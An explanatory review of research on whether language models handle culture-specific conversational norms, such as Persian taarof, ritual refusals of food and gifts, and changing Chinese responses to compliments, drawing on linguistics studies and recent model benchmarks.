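# Testing language models on conversational norms that differ across cultures

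## The situations, and why they are hard for a language model

A conversational norm is a shared expectation about what one should say to a given person in a given situation. People almost everywhere offer food, give gifts, compliment each other and ask how a new job is going, but the fitting reply differs from one culture to another. In recent years researchers have tested whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can recognise or produce that reply. Most of the published results are for models older or smaller than the leading ones of December 2026, so they are better evidence of where the difficulties are than of how well the best current models handle them.

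*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with 450 short role-plays about taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often do not mean their offers, refusals and insistence literally. In one, set in an office in Iran, the model plays an employee and the user plays the boss, who gets up to pour a coffee and asks whether the employee would like one.

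When a boss offers an employee coffee in a British or American office, "yes, thanks" is a good answer. It is honest if the employee wants coffee, it saves the boss from asking twice, and it includes thanks. An Iranian employee is expected to refuse first, with something like "no, please don't trouble yourself". The boss recognises the courtesy and offers again, and then the employee can accept. The employee gets coffee either way, but saying "yes, thanks" at once omits the step of declining to be waited on by a superior. A Persian speaker may well notice that omission much as an English speaker notices a missing "please".

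The employee's "no" is a ritual refusal that both sides expect, and it does not mean that the employee wants to decline. The norm is not strict, since native Persian speakers in the same study gave the expected kind of reply only about four times in five.

### Terms from the study of politeness

Situations like these belong to pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean by their words. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field's main concepts, including the speech act. In the philosopher J. L. Austin's sense, a speech act is an utterance that performs an action as well as conveying information. For example, "Can you open the window?" is grammatically a question about ability, but it is usually a request. Similarly, the boss's question about coffee serves as an offer, and the employee says "no" as a courtesy.

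The best-known theory of why people use such courtesies comes from *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987). It is based on face, the public standing a person claims in an interaction, which others can respect or damage. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face. Even an offer threatens negative face, because it obliges the hearer to respond and may leave them indebted.

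In this theory, how much softening an act needs depends on three factors, which Brown and Levinson added together: W = D + P + R. W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition in that culture. As an example of R, *Power & Solidarity*, a teaching page from Truman State University, notes that borrowing a book for a week takes more politeness than borrowing a pen for a minute, and that borrowing a car takes much more than either.

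In the coffee scene, P is large because the other person is the boss, and R is small. The sum gives a rough idea of how polite the employee should be, but not of what form the politeness should take, which is where the two offices differ. A British employee might show the extra politeness by thanking the boss more warmly, and an Iranian employee by refusing.

Critics have gone further and accused the theory of a Western, or even "Anglo", bias. As Leech and Larina (2014) summarise the criticism in *Politeness*, the theory dwells on threats to face and assumes individuals of roughly equal standing who guard their own territory, whereas many Eastern societies care more about the group and its hierarchy. They also note that Brown and Levinson always expected their principles to apply differently between and within cultures. Leech and Larina themselves place East and West at different points on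 the same scales.

Leech's alternative explains politeness in terms of value instead of threat. A polite speaker expresses a high value for whatever belongs to the other person, or a low value for whatever belongs to the speaker. The ritual refusal fits this well, since the employee puts a low value on their own wish for coffee. But the rule includes several demands, such as generosity, modesty, agreement and tact, and these can conflict. For example, a Japanese hostess who has cooked all afternoon may tell her guests that there is nothing to eat, but please begin. She can't recommend the food, as generosity requires, without being immodest.

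Praise produces the sharpest clash between agreeing with the speaker and being modest. Spencer-Oatey and Ng (2002) explain in *Reconsidering Chinese modesty* that agreeing with a compliment keeps the peace but amounts to self-praise, while denying it is modest but contradicts someone who was being kind. No reply fully satisfies both demands, so different communities may well have settled on different conventions for responding.

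The linguist Yueguo Gu described one such convention in Chinese, the "self-denigration maxim", under which speakers lower themselves and raise the other person. His example, which Spencer-Oatey and Ng reproduce, is an exchange of surnames. Translated literally, one man asks for the other's "precious surname". The other replies that "little brother's" surname is Li and asks for a "respectable surname" in return. The first man gives his own as "my worthless surname". These phrases are conventional and don't mean that either man thinks poorly of his family. Chen, whom Spencer-Oatey and Ng also quote, similarly says that a speaker turning down praise has to appear humble, which is different from thinking humbly. Surveys disagree a good deal about how often Chinese speakers actually turn down praise.

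An outsider who misses all this commits what the linguist Jenny Thomas called pragmatic failure, the inability to understand what is meant by what is said. Leech and Larina quote her example of Russian pupils learning English. When a teacher in an English classroom asks "Would you like to read?", it is an instruction. The Russian pupils often thought the teacher was asking what they preferred and answered "no, I wouldn't", without meaning to be rude. Thomas distinguished this kind of mistake, where the listener misunderstands what a phrase is being used to do, from mistakes about the social situation, such as misjudging what one owes a superior. A model that says yes to the coffee could be making either mistake, and we can't tell which from its reply alone.

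### How training gives a model a default register

A language model learns conversational norms in two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, so it is likely to answer an offer the way those documents usually do. Companies seldom publish the mix of languages in this text. Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models put multilingual text at about 8% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), less than half the share of computer code. Some English text reflects manners that aren't British or American, including novels by Iranian writers and some etiquette guides. But with proportions like these, most offers of coffee in a model's training data will be answered with "yes, thanks".

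Developers then pay people to compare replies, and further training shifts the model towards the ones the raters prefer. Raters tend to see a prompt and two answers, with a guideline to favour what is helpful, clear and friendly. A reply that turns down what the user has just offered presumably looks unhelpful to most of them. This account is plausible but largely untested. If it is right, the two stages together would leave a model with a default register, a manner of speaking it uses when nothing in the prompt points to a culture.

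Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, a small Llama 3 model and Dorna, a version of that Llama model with extra training on Persian text. All five did far better on scenes where taarof would be out of place than on scenes that called for it, which the researchers attributed to a bias towards "Western-style directness". The results show a strong tendency to accept offers and speak plainly, but they don't establish its cause.

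"Directness" may not be quite the right word either. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), which tested twelve models on everyday interaction in Bangladesh, found that they were too polite. Bangla speakers choose forms of address according to their relationship with the other person, and the models overused the formal ones. Leech and Larina's distinction between absolute and relative politeness shows why this is an error. "Could I possibly interrupt?" is very courteous on the absolute scale, which ignores context, but relative to a family argument at the dinner table it sounds coldly sarcastic. In both the Persian and the Bangladeshi results, the models could be said to talk like a helpful stranger at a service desk, who is explicit, courteous, a little formal, and inclined to take people at their word. This description is not a tested mechanism, but it seems closer to the behaviour than "Western"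 or "direct" alone. The register also changed with the language, as all five models in the Persian test came closer to Persian expectations when the researchers translated the scenes into Persian.

### Five reasons to expect difficulty

**People may mean the opposite of what they say.** At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The driver still expects to be paid, and the passenger should insist on paying rather than say "thank you so much" and get out. *VakyArth* (2026), which tested four models in four Indian languages, found a similar problem with South Asian speech, where people strongly avoid refusing outright. The models took indirect refusals literally, and all four failed to recognise a conventional phrase as an invitation to stay for a meal.

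Ritual phrases are harder in one respect than the hints that pragmatics textbooks usually discuss. In an example that Ma and colleagues repeat, Ann asks Bill whether he sells paste, and Bill says that he sells rubber cement. Ann can infer that he means no, because his answer would otherwise be irrelevant. A ritual "no, thank you" is a complete and sensible answer to an offer, so only someone who knows the convention has a reason to look for another meaning. Chinese speakers have to distinguish two kinds of refusal. CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, describes ritual refusals, which a guest normally makes several times before accepting, and substantive refusals, in which the guest really means no.

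**A reply that is wrong in one country may be right in another.** Thanking a taxi driver is good manners in many places, so a model that does it in the wrong place has not made an error of fact or grammar. Similarly, a British host may add "please don't worry if you have other plans" to an invitation out of consideration. According to Leech and Larina, a Russian guest could hear this as a sign that the host does not really want company. Training text contains both patterns, each correct in its own setting, and a compromise between them helps nobody. The right choice may depend on a single country cue, a statement in the prompt of where the exchange takes place, which the user may leave out. More training text cannot fully solve this, because without the cue even a model that knew every norm would have to guess the country.

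**Rank and setting determine whether a norm applies.** Another of the taarof scenes reverses the roles in the coffee example. The model plays a chief executive in Iran, and an employee who has brought a traditional tea to a meeting offers some. Here the executive should accept, because declining could look disrespectful. About 30% of the scenes are of this type, and a model that has only learned the rule "Iranians refuse first" will get them wrong. Earlier refusals matter too. A guest who has already turned down chocolate a couple of times, and whose host now says "I won't take no for an answer", should take a piece. The right response therefore depends on the country, the relationship, the occasion and the number of refusals so far, and a three-sentence prompt may only hint at some of these.

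**Sometimes only the style changes, and the content stays the same.** "Help me, please" is a courteous request in Russian, even to a stranger, where an English speaker would say "could you possibly". *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), on English-Japanese translation, describes how speakers of two languages can have the same intention but follow different norms for how polite and direct to be, and how much to soften or strengthen what they say. A translation can therefore get every fact right and still give offence. A general politeness check does not catch this problem. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran the Llama 3 replies through an automatic politeness classifier, it rated most of them polite, including many that broke the Persian norm.

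**People seldom write down the everyday exchanges that teach these norms.** According to Gohari Sadr and colleagues, Persian speakers learn taarof through years of immersion and social feedback, not formal instruction. Scholars and etiquette guides do describe the norms. The same researchers found 30 types of taarof in 15 published references, and a large model has quite possibly been trained on some of these. But few people record particular cases, such as how they came to accept a cup of coffee, with the details of rank, tone and setting from which a child in Tehran learns when the rule applies. The models did best on scenes about gifts. The researchers guess that this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for an initial refusal there, which would put more examples into the training text. Written rules can also mislead. Spencer-Oatey and Ng quote a 1998 book by Gao and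 Ting-Toomey as saying that accepting a compliment outright is impolite in Chinese, but most of the 326 students they surveyed in Mainland China and Hong Kong thought that a plain "thank you" was fine.

### The positions a model can speak from

People don't offer drinks to chatbots, so a test that presents a model with an offer of coffee has to put the model in a situation where the offer makes sense. There are several ways to do this.

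A model can play a character or act as an adviser. It plays a character in the taarof scenes, where each prompt gives it a role such as employee, chief executive or friend, and its reply counts as that person's. It acts as an adviser when, for instance, a user who has just started work in Tehran asks what to say to the boss. Selection tests, in which the model picks from given answers, are close to advice, because the model has to identify a suitable reply without producing one in conversation. The two positions place different demands on the model, because explaining a norm is different from following it. Someone who has read a guidebook can explain the custom of refusing a first offer and still accept coffee the first time it is offered.

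When a user asks a model to draft or translate a message, the user already has something to say, perhaps a refusal to a business partner in Osaka, and the model has to find the wording. A mistake probably does the most harm in this situation, because the message goes out under the user's name and the reader will blame the user. The user may also be unable to spot the mistake, having asked for help because they do not know the other culture's habits.

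Finally, a model can speak as itself. Users thank it, praise its work and ask what it is good at, and some cultures have norms for how to reply in each case. It is unclear how a model should respond to a compliment from a user in Chengdu, because these norms developed between people who had face to protect. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) starts from the premise that a model should respond in line with the user's cultural background. As the title indicates, the models could often infer that background but did not act on it in their replies. Not everyone will accept the premise, and a user may have good reasons not to want replies adjusted to their background.

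Most of the tests put the model in the position of a character or an adviser, where it is easiest to write an answer key (the set of replies or judgements counted as correct). The results may not fully carry over to the other positions. A model that accepts the boss's coffee too quickly in a role-play might still write an appropriate letter of refusal to a client in Isfahan, if the user mentions where the client lives.

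## How people offer and accept food and gifts

Anyone who writes an answer key for a scene about coffee or chocolate needs to know how people respond to offers. Even specialists can get this wrong. Sara Mills, a linguist at Sheffield Hallam University, once went to a café with her research group on Arabic politeness and asked who wanted a coffee. Her English colleague Karen Grainger said yes. The Arabic speakers all said no, as they would to any first offer, and Mills took them at their word. The group worked out what had happened only when they talked about it later. Grainger, Kerkam and colleagues (2015) later compared four real encounters, two among Libyans and two among English people, in *Offering and hospitality in Arabic and English*.

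Linguists study offers in several ways, each with limitations. Audio recordings keep the exact words, but someone has to be recording when a host offers food, so the collections are small. Observers who write down what they hear can gather hundreds of exchanges, though they tend to miss hesitations and perhaps some repeated refusals. Questionnaires put the same situation to everyone, which makes groups easier to compare, but the answers only show what people think they would say. Interviews are the best way to find out why people refuse, but people may describe the manners they approve of instead of their own.

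Large collections of transcribed talk might supply more examples of offers, but no search for particular words will find them all, because an offer can be as short as "tea?". Barron (2017), in *The speech act of 'offers' in Irish English*, compared offers in matching Irish and British collections and concluded that such work also needs close reading of individual cases.

### A Persian offer, turn by turn

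Suppose a guest visits a family in Tehran. The host holds out a tray of tea and says *befarmaid*, roughly "please, go ahead". The guest declines and asks the host not to go to any trouble. The host insists, perhaps adding that the tea is already on the tray. The guest may decline once more before taking a glass and thanking the host with a phrase that literally means "may your hand not hurt".

Each turn supports the other person's standing. By offering, the host treats the guest as someone worth serving, and by declining, the guest shows more concern for the host's trouble than for their own thirst. If the host insists, the guest has some reason to think the offer is sincere and can accept without looking greedy. Ahmadi Beni (2022), in *Taarof in Iranian speech etiquette*, reports the anthropologist William Beeman's view that taarof needs language that raises the other person and lowers the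 speaker, and that both people can use at once without contradiction. A ritual allows this, although two people can't literally each be humbler than the other.

Koutlaki (2002), in *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, studied two recorded casual conversations and interviewed native Persian speakers. Koutlaki describes Persian face as having two related sides, pride and honour, and argues that offers and thanks add to it. This reverses the emphasis of Brown and Levinson's theory, in which an offer is partly an intrusion. Two conversations are too few to show how often Persian speakers go through the whole sequence. But if Koutlaki is right, this helps explain why an immediate "yes, please" could disappoint a host, who then has no chance to insist.

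Taarof does not always include a refusal. According to Ahmadi Beni, a younger person at a doorway asks an older one to go first, and the older person bows slightly and goes. A subordinate does the same for a boss. Between a man and a woman, age decides who goes first, although some Iranians now say "ladies first". Presumably there is less to negotiate when both people already know who ranks higher. In other cases, someone refuses an offer and never accepts it. Ahmadi Beni cites a Persian dictionary that illustrates taarof with a speaker who insisted repeatedly, but whose guest still would not have lunch.

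### Invitations that English speakers don't mean

English speakers also make offers they don't want accepted. Isaacs and Clark (1990) collected 156 invitations and offers for *Ostensible invitations*, mostly from students at Stanford University. They call an invitation ostensible when both people know the speaker doesn't mean it seriously.

In their main example, Ross has arranged to study with Cathy, whom he is dating, on a Friday evening. Friends then ask him to leave that night for a football weekend in Berkeley. He calls Cathy to cancel, explains the new plan and asks, "Do you want to come?" She says that she'll pass. Both later told the researchers that Ross had not meant for her to accept and that she had known this.

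Isaacs and Clark use the case to define the category. Ross pretends to invite Cathy, and both of them recognise the pretence. Cathy plays along by answering as if the invitation were real. If she had asked whether he really meant it, Ross could not honestly have said yes or no, because in other circumstances he would have liked her company. He never states his actual purpose, which is to break the date while assuring her that he still likes her. The invitation is not a lie because both sides recognise the pretence, and the same is true of the Iranian employee's "no" to the boss's coffee.

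How did Cathy know? Isaacs and Clark compared 72 insincere invitations with 72 genuine ones and found several clues, with these frequencies:

| What the inviter does | Insincere | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Invites someone who evidently can't come or wouldn't want to | 44% | 7% |
| Invites only after the other person has hinted or asked | 75% | 19% |
| Gives no reason to accept beyond courtesy | 82% | 47% |
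| Lets the matter drop after a first refusal or hesitation | 82% | 26% |
| Leaves the time and place vague | 69% | 8% |
| Hedges with words such as "well", "I guess" or "if you want" | 42% | 19% |

The figures for letting the matter drop cover only cases where the other person hesitated or declined, and the figures for vagueness cover only cases where the time and place were not already obvious. The seventh clue is half-hearted delivery, such as mumbling, pausing or looking away, which occurred in 61% of the insincere invitations and far fewer of the genuine ones.

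Several clues often appear together. In one exchange, a student named Dan overhears a group leaving for the cinema, asks whether everyone is going, and says he would like to see the film. Peter replies, with two "uh"s and a false start, that Dan can come if he wants and that it doesn't really matter. Dan solicited the invitation, and Peter hedged it and gave him no reason to accept.

This evidence comes mostly from memory. Isaacs and Clark asked 52 students to write down one sincere and one insincere invitation each, which produced 104 of the 156 examples. Another 40 came from interviews in which ten students re-enacted exchanges they remembered, ten from pairs of friends interviewed separately, and only two from recorded telephone calls. The students knew which kind of invitation they were reporting, so they may have remembered the insincere ones as more hesitant than they were. The researchers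 accept that many details must be wrong.

When someone turned down a genuine invitation, the inviter tried again in 17 of 23 cases. These American students, like the host in Tehran, tended to insist when they meant the invitation. This is the most useful result for comparing cultures. It is also probably more reliable than the result about hedging, because it is easier to remember whether someone asked twice than how often they said "well".

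### Telling a ritual refusal from a real one

When a Persian host makes an offer, the guest has to judge whether it is sincere, and the host has to judge whether the guest's "no" is final.

Persian speakers seem to recognize ostensible invitations by much the same clues as people in California. In *A Socio-Pragmatic Comparative Study of Ostensible Invitations in English and Farsi*, Salmani-Nodoushan repeated Isaacs and Clark's work on a larger scale for a master's dissertation at the University of Isfahan. Forty-five field workers reported 566 ostensible and 607 genuine invitations, and interviews with students and pairs of friends added 177 more. Salmani-Nodoushan concluded that ostensible invitations in Persian follow the same norms as in English, although the inviter's sex, age and social class affected which kind of invitation they made. When a taxi driver tells a passenger to "be my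 guest", for example, the offer is easy to recognize as ostensible because both people know that the driver lives on fares, which makes it implausible.

Insistence may be a less reliable clue, however. CARLA, summarising research by Zohreh Eslami on Persian and American invitations, notes that people expect to repeat an invitation several times whether it is genuine or ostensible. This fits badly with the American figures above, in which most inviters dropped an insincere invitation at once. If the pattern does hold for Persian, a guest who hears the offer a second time still can't be sure it is sincere, and has to look for other signs, such as whether the host has named a day or started to lay another place at the table.

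It is harder for a host to tell whether a refusal is sincere than for a guest to tell whether an invitation is. Babai Shishavan (2016), in *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian*, observed how Persian speakers refused genuine offers and then discussed such refusals with focus groups. The ritual refusals had the features that Isaacs and Clark describe, but these were not always enough to distinguish them from real ones. This does not necessarily contradict Salmani-Nodoushan, who studied insincere invitations. An inviter can reveal insincerity by being vague about the time and place, but a guest who says "no, thank you" has no arrangements to be vague about. Babai Shishavan also connects ritual refusal with *ru-dar-bayesti*, a feeling of distance out of respect. A guest who feels this strongly may well keep refusing while hungry, in the same words as someone who has just eaten.

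Grainger and colleagues recorded a Libyan conversation in which a host keeps offering food until she accepts that her guest doesn't want any more. Najwa has invited friends to lunch and tells Amal to have a piece of cake. Amal says that she really doesn't want any and wishes Najwa good health, a conventional way of thanking her. Najwa again asks her, in God's name, to have some. Amal says that she is on a diet, and Najwa tells her to take the day off. Amal refuses the cake a third time but takes a spoonful of nuts. Najwa presses a second spoonful on her, which Amal accepts at once. When Najwa offers a third, Amal declines. Najwa asks her to have just one more "and make me feel good". Amal swears to God that she doesn't want any, and Najwa says, "Just as you like."

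According to the researchers, Najwa could take the last refusal as real because it came after so many rounds and because Amal invoked God to show that she was sincere. The number of rounds is the more convincing reason, since their word-by-word translation has Amal swearing by God in her first refusal and in most of the later ones, so Najwa can't have learned much from the oath. The refusal's position in the sequence probably mattered more, along with what Amal had already eaten. A reader who saw only the last two lines couldn't tell whether the "no" was real.

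### Where a refusal settles the matter sooner

The two English encounters that Grainger and colleagues describe are much shorter. In one, a man brings his neighbour a passport form he has countersigned for her son. She asks him in because it is cold, and he says he has to dash. She suggests a cup of tea, "just for a minute". He explains that he has to collect his children from school, and she thanks him and says goodbye. In the other, two friends have been drinking cocktails in a garden for an hour when the host offers another Pimm's. The guest says she will be leaving soon. The host offers pitta bread and hummus, the guest says she has a half-made lasagne at home, and the host laughs and lets her go.

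Both English hosts made a second offer, as Najwa did, but they changed what they were offering and stopped after the second refusal. They also mostly asked questions, such as "Do you want another Pimms?", where Najwa used commands. Grainger and colleagues attribute this to the value English hosts place on a guest's freedom to say no. They add that among middle-class English people, offering another drink can be a hint that it is time to leave. The host may have offered hummus to show that she hadn't meant the drink as a hint.

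These four conversations illustrate the difference well but are weak evidence that it is general. The researchers recorded the Libyan conversations but wrote down the English ones from memory, which may account for some of the difference in length. They also took part in all four conversations and chose them as good examples, and they say they are not making general claims about Arabic or English.

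In some places a single refusal may be enough. *Ah no honestly we're okay* (2007), also by Barron, followed Irish students of German through a year in Germany. The students, along with native speakers of German and of Irish English, completed a written task designed to bring out whole sequences of offers and refusals. Over the year, the Irish students wrote fewer ritual second offers and made their first refusals more forceful, using words like the "honestly" in the title.

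The two changes go together. In Ireland, a guest can begin with a mild "no" because the host will ask again. If a German host is likely to accept the first answer, the guest has to answer clearly straight away, and a hungry guest who refuses only out of politeness may get nothing. Because the dialogues were written, they are better evidence of what the students had learned to expect than of how people in Germany actually respond to offers. They also count against the idea of a single Western way of answering offers, since Ireland and Germany are both Western.

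### Gifts in China

The best-known study of Chinese gift-giving is *The sequential organisation of gift offering and acceptance in Chinese* by Zhu, Li and Qian (2000), who used an observation sheet to record 71 exchanges. The observer noted the age, sex, education and occupation of both people, their relationship, the occasion and the type of gift, then wrote down what each person said as accurately as possible.

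They called the pattern in these exchanges a "seesaw". The giver offers, the recipient declines, the giver offers again, and the recipient accepts. The giver repeats the offer to show that it is sincere, and the recipient declines to find out whether it is. Zhu and colleagues interpret the pattern through *li*, the Chinese notion of proper ritual conduct.

Seven years later, *Chinese Culture of Social Interactions* (Wang, 2007) used the same sheet with 108 people in Hangzhou and Huzhou. One of them reported an exchange between two colleagues. The giver thanks the recipient for helping him, then mentions that he happened to see two T-shirts that would fit. The recipient looks surprised and says he doesn't need them. The giver says, "You should not let me down." The recipient says nothing, so the giver asks why he is so unwilling to accept. The recipient protests that he didn't mean it that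 way and just hadn't expected a present. He is now defending himself against a charge of unfriendliness, and it is awkward to keep refusing.

Only 62% of Wang's exchanges contained a seesaw. In the other 38%, the recipient took the gift without declining it first. For example, one person gave a relative 800 yuan for getting into a higher school, and the relative asked how much it was and said thank you. When an employee brought his boss some home-made specialties, the boss just said, "Oh, thank you." An answer key that required a refusal in every Chinese gift scene would have marked 38% of these real exchanges as wrong.

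Wang suggests that people skip the refusal when they are close, when they are young, when they like the gift, or when it isn't worth much. People aged 30 or under were about two-thirds of the informants but about 90% of those who reported no refusal. If each informant reported one exchange, roughly half of the younger group's exchanges had no refusal, compared with about one in nine of the older group's. Wang attributes this difference to Western influence since China opened up in 1978. Younger people may instead have mostly reported gifts between friends, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

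The argument about closeness is partly circular, because Wang treats the T-shirt seesaw as proof that the two colleagues were not close. The results also don't establish that Chinese customs have changed, since Wang gives no comparable percentage from the earlier study. Nearly four-fifths of the informants were teachers or students, who may not be typical.

Opening a gift can cause as much trouble as accepting it. The usual advice to travellers is that a Chinese recipient will put a wrapped present aside and open it after the giver has left, whereas a British or American giver often hopes to see it opened. Waiting keeps the recipient from seeming greedy and spares both people embarrassment if the present is too cheap or the wrong size, while opening it at once lets the recipient show the giver how pleased they are.

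There is little research on when people open gifts, and the observation sheet that both Chinese studies used has no entry for it. Some of Wang's recipients looked at their presents and praised them on the spot, including a friend who called a souvenir "very nice" and a teenager who admired some clothes from a classmate. We don't know whether these gifts were wrapped, and all of the people were friends or classmates. When people open a gift probably depends on closeness and age, as refusing does, but this is a guess.

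### When refusing gives offence

In Libya, a guest is expected to refuse at first, because accepting too soon looks greedy. But a guest who never accepts anything denies the host a chance to be generous and may insult them. According to Grainger and colleagues, hosts in both countries have a duty to offer, and an Arab host also has something like a right to have the guest accept. They cite a study by Mahmoud Al-Khatib, who reports that people in Jordan see an invitation made without insistence as mere courtesy and a guest who accepts without reluctance as gluttonous.

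Rank can make it even harder to refuse. In the other Libyan encounter, a relative named Abdulaziz arrives as a family is sitting down to dinner. The husband tells him that his horse is fast, an idiom meaning that he has come just in time to eat. Abdulaziz puts his hand on his heart to refuse and says he has already had dinner. The husband then says "in the name of Allah", which people say before eating, and Abdulaziz gives in. The researchers think that being ten years older gave the husband the standing to insist and may have made Abdulaziz feel obliged to accept. Higher rank can also oblige someone to accept, as with the Iranian chief executive whose employee offers tea.

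People who really don't want something can refuse without offence. A good excuse helps, especially one that involves a duty to somebody else, such as collecting children from school. A guest can also promise to accept another time, or take something small, as Amal did by taking nuts and leaving the cake. One of Wang's informants reported that a teacher, faced with several presents from a grateful parent, kept the flowers and asked him to take back the rest. Refusing most of the gift was probably honourable, since an expensive present to a teacher can look like a bribe. Another recipient told a subordinate that two gift vouchers would be "in violation of principles", but took them when the subordinate replied that it was only a small token. It is hard to tell from the written exchange whether the boss's objection was sincere or part of the ritual.

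### Different in kind, or in degree?

Zhu and colleagues argue that *li* differs significantly from the Western concept of politeness in both content and structure. If so, a Chinese exchange of repeated offers and refusals and an English host's "go on, just for a minute" may look alike but be different things. Grainger and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of Arabic and English. They find the same elements in both languages, and think the languages differ in how strongly convention requires those elements and in which settings. English people also turn down a first offer when, for instance, a host offers them more food at home. On this view, the Arabic speakers in the café were following a rule that Mills already knew, in a place where she wasn't used to it.

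People's behavior mostly supports Grainger and colleagues. Hosts in Libya and England make second offers, American students repeat invitations they mean, and many Chinese recipients accept a gift straight away. Customs have changed within England, too. Grainger and colleagues cite historical research by Qu, who found that pressing food on guests was also common there until the 17th century.

The case for a difference in kind is stronger for what people think they are doing. Najwa asks Amal to eat for Najwa's own sake, which makes sense if a host gains honour from a guest's appetite. An English host might feel something similar, but would be more likely to talk about whether the guest has time. Koutlaki's interviews and Babai Shishavan's focus groups are evidence that Persian speakers connect these exchanges with honour and respect, though interviews of this kind can make a culture sound more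 uniform than it is. A proper test would record many speakers of each language in the same situations with the same method. Grainger and colleagues say this was outside the scope of their work.

Even if the difference is only one of degree, it can affect who gets a coffee. Mills had to either ask again or go to the counter, and a language model playing the guest has to either accept or refuse.

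## How people answer praise and speak of their own achievements

Pomerantz (1978), in *Compliment Responses*, described a compliment as both a gift, which the recipient can accept with a "thank you", and a judgement, which the recipient can agree or disagree with. Pomerantz traced the conflict between agreeing with praise and staying modest to this combination, and noted that recipients quite often do something other than simply accept.

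Most later research sorts compliment responses into three types. Suppose a listener tells a student named Xiaohong that she did well in a speech contest. She can accept the compliment ("Thank you! I also think my speech went quite well"), deflect it ("I really don't know. I think my speech is just okay") or reject it ("Oh no. I don't even know what I'm talking about"). These replies come from an experiment in *Evaluations of Chinese compliment responses* (Jia, 2026).

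Deflection is the loosest of these categories. In Spencer-Oatey and Ng's examples, someone praised for a possession says that a friend gave it to them, and a host praised for the food says "have some more since you like it". Chinese also has set phrases for rejecting praise, such as *ni guo jiang le*, "you praise me too much".

### The change in Xi'an

The linguist Rong Chen published the best-known figures on Chinese compliment responses in 1993. Chen asked students in Xi'an, and a group of Americans, to write down how they would answer various compliments. The Americans accepted 39% of the time, and the Xi'an students almost never did. For Chen and Yang (2010), in *Responding to compliments in Chinese*, Chen and a colleague repeated the survey with a younger group of students in the same city. Yun He (2012), in *Different generations, different face?*, dates the two surveys to 1991 and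 2008. Jia gives the results for Xi'an as follows:

| Survey year | Accept | Deflect | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 95.7% |
| 2008 | 62.6% | 28.3% | 9.1% |

Some of the fall in rejection comes from a change in classification. Chen counted explanations given in response to praise as rejection in 1993 but as deflection in 2010. Jia calculates that without these explanations, the 1993 rejection rate drops from 95.7% to 76.9%. Spencer-Oatey and Ng also excluded expressions of embarrassment, such as *bu hao yisi* ("I'm embarrassed"), which left 50.7% of replies as clear rejections. The fall is still large from that lower starting point, and the change in classification hardly affects the rise in acceptance.

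Questionnaires may also exaggerate the change because, as Yun He objects, they record what people think would be appropriate. Jia's summary of earlier research includes two places where researchers used both a questionnaire and a more natural method. In a 2002 study in Kunming, people accepted 7% of compliments on a questionnaire and about 16% in conversations that researchers observed. In a 2019 study of students in Beijing, the figures were 56% on a written questionnaire and 48% in a more natural experiment. If people write down whichever reply is currently approved, a questionnaire will understate acceptance when the norm is to refuse and overstate it when the norm is to accept. This is partly useful to someone writing an answer key, who wants to know which reply is approved.

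### Was Western influence the cause?

Chen and Yang attribute the change to Western cultural influence in Xi'an since the early 1990s. The timing fits, but two surveys of students can show only that the answers changed, not why, and much else changed in China during those 17 years. Yun He mentions the government's reform policies, which encouraged individual ambition and achievement. Those policies could have made young people more willing to acknowledge their successes even without Western influence.

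Comparisons between people with more and less exposure to Western habits give little support to the theory that such exposure makes Chinese speakers accept more compliments. In a 2009 study summarized by Jia, Chinese speakers living in Australia accepted 49% of compliments. Students in Xi'an accepted 63% at about the same time, although the two questionnaires may not be fully comparable.

Chiang and Pochtrager (1993), in *A Pilot Study of Compliment Responses*, read 18 imaginary compliments aloud to 15 American-born women in and around New York and 15 Mandarin-speaking women who had lived in the United States for nine months on average. All answered in English. The Mandarin speakers played down or denied the praise in 70% of their replies, compared with 3% for the Americans. Many said "thank you" and then disagreed. One answered a compliment on a baby's looks by calling it "such an ugly baby",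 while an American called the child an "adorable little thing". The Mandarin speakers may not have absorbed many American habits, since they had arrived recently and were recruited through Chinese churches in Queens. But the result supports Chen's finding that rejection was common among Chinese speakers in the early 1990s.

Other studies from the 1990s make Chen's starting point less certain. Spencer-Oatey and Ng list a 1995 study in which mainland students accepted 20% of compliments outright and clearly rejected only 8%. In a 1996 study, about 60% of mainland students' replies included some acceptance. Either Xi'an was unusually traditional in 1991 or Chen's questionnaire drew unusually modest answers. In both cases, China as a whole changed less than the Xi'an figures suggest, so there is less change to attribute to Western influence.

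Chen reports in *Chinese Politeness* (2023) that dinner hosts also offer food to their guests much less than they did 14 years earlier, and argues that both changes are variations on one theme that general models of politeness can capture. This may be right, but a theory general enough to cover both the old and the new replies to praise doesn't explain why people moved from one to the other.

### What friends say over dinner

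Yun He recorded 16 restaurant dinners among friends, with 119 people in all, in mainland China between October 2008 and January 2009, during or soon after the second Xi'an survey. At eight of the dinners the friends had grown up before the reforms of the late 1970s, and at the other eight they had grown up after them. Yun He later played or read passages back to the speakers and asked whether a remark was a compliment and what the reply had meant.

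The older group accepted praise 49% of the time and rejected it 42% of the time, while the younger group accepted it 66% of the time and rejected it 21%. The rest in both groups accepted the praise with some qualification. Rejection was still common in conversation, even among young people, at a time when it had nearly disappeared from the questionnaires in Xi'an.

Yun He attributes the difference between the groups to how they grew up. The difference could also come from age, if people become more modest as they get older. One round of recordings can't separate the two explanations. The younger group's percentages are also imprecise because they come from only 53 replies.

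These percentages leave out the 186 compliments that got no answer in words. By comparison, the two groups combined accepted 107 compliments. Saying nothing was the most common response to praise at these dinners, but few answer keys are likely to include it.

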